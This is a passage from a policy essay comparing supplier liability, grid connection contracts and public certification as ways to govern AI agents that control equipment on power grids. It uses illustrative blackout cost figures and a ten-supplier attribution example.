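There is a serious case for relying on liability instead of certificates. Suppliers know more about their agents than any regulator does, and if they had to pay for the damage their agents caused, they would have a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions. Nobody would need to work out in advance which tests to require. Newcomers could connect without waiting, insurers would charge careless suppliers more, and the rules could not go out of date because a court would judge each accident on its facts.

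Liability works best when the harm is modest and has one clear cause, but the harm from a fleet failure may be large and have no single clear cause. A blackout that cuts off 5,000 megawatts of demand for six hours leaves customers without 30,000 megawatt-hours. At an illustrative cost of $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the damage is $300 million, which a supplier with $20 million in assets could not pay. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers make money by pooling risks that occur at different times, and agents that share a model may all produce claims on the same day.

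A blackout may be impossible to attribute to any one supplier. Suppose ten suppliers' fleets of agents each add 100 megawatts of demand in the same minute, causing a blackout on a grid with 600 megawatts of free reserve. Any one supplier can correctly say that the blackout would have happened without its agents, because the other nine fleets would still have added 900 megawatts. Courts can get around this problem, for example by dividing damages by market share, but they rarely do. A supplier deciding how much to spend on precautions could therefore reasonably expect to escape liability.

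Contracts avoid some of these difficulties. Every agent that controls equipment on a grid needs the operator's permission in some form, so the connection agreement can require version numbers, ramp limits, notice of changes and access to logs. An operator can revise its standard agreement in months. If the supplier breaks the agreement, the operator can suspend the agents without proving in court that they caused damage. Most of the behaviour and monitoring requirements proposed earlier could go into such an agreement, so operators need not wait for a law to protect themselves.

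However, contracts bind only those who sign them. When the data centres in PJM's territory switched to their own generators in July, the effects spread across the whole eastern interconnection, including to neighbouring operators that had no agreement with them. A small rural cooperative may also have little bargaining power with a large AI company. Suppliers could choose the operator with the weakest terms, and its neighbours would share the risk.

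If an agent's worst failure would affect only one operator's grid and that operator's reserves could cover it, a contract backed by ordinary liability is probably enough, and a public certificate would add cost for little benefit. There is a stronger case for a public rule when the combined response of a fleet of agents could exceed those reserves or affect other grids. A single operator is also least able to see all the agents involved in those cases.
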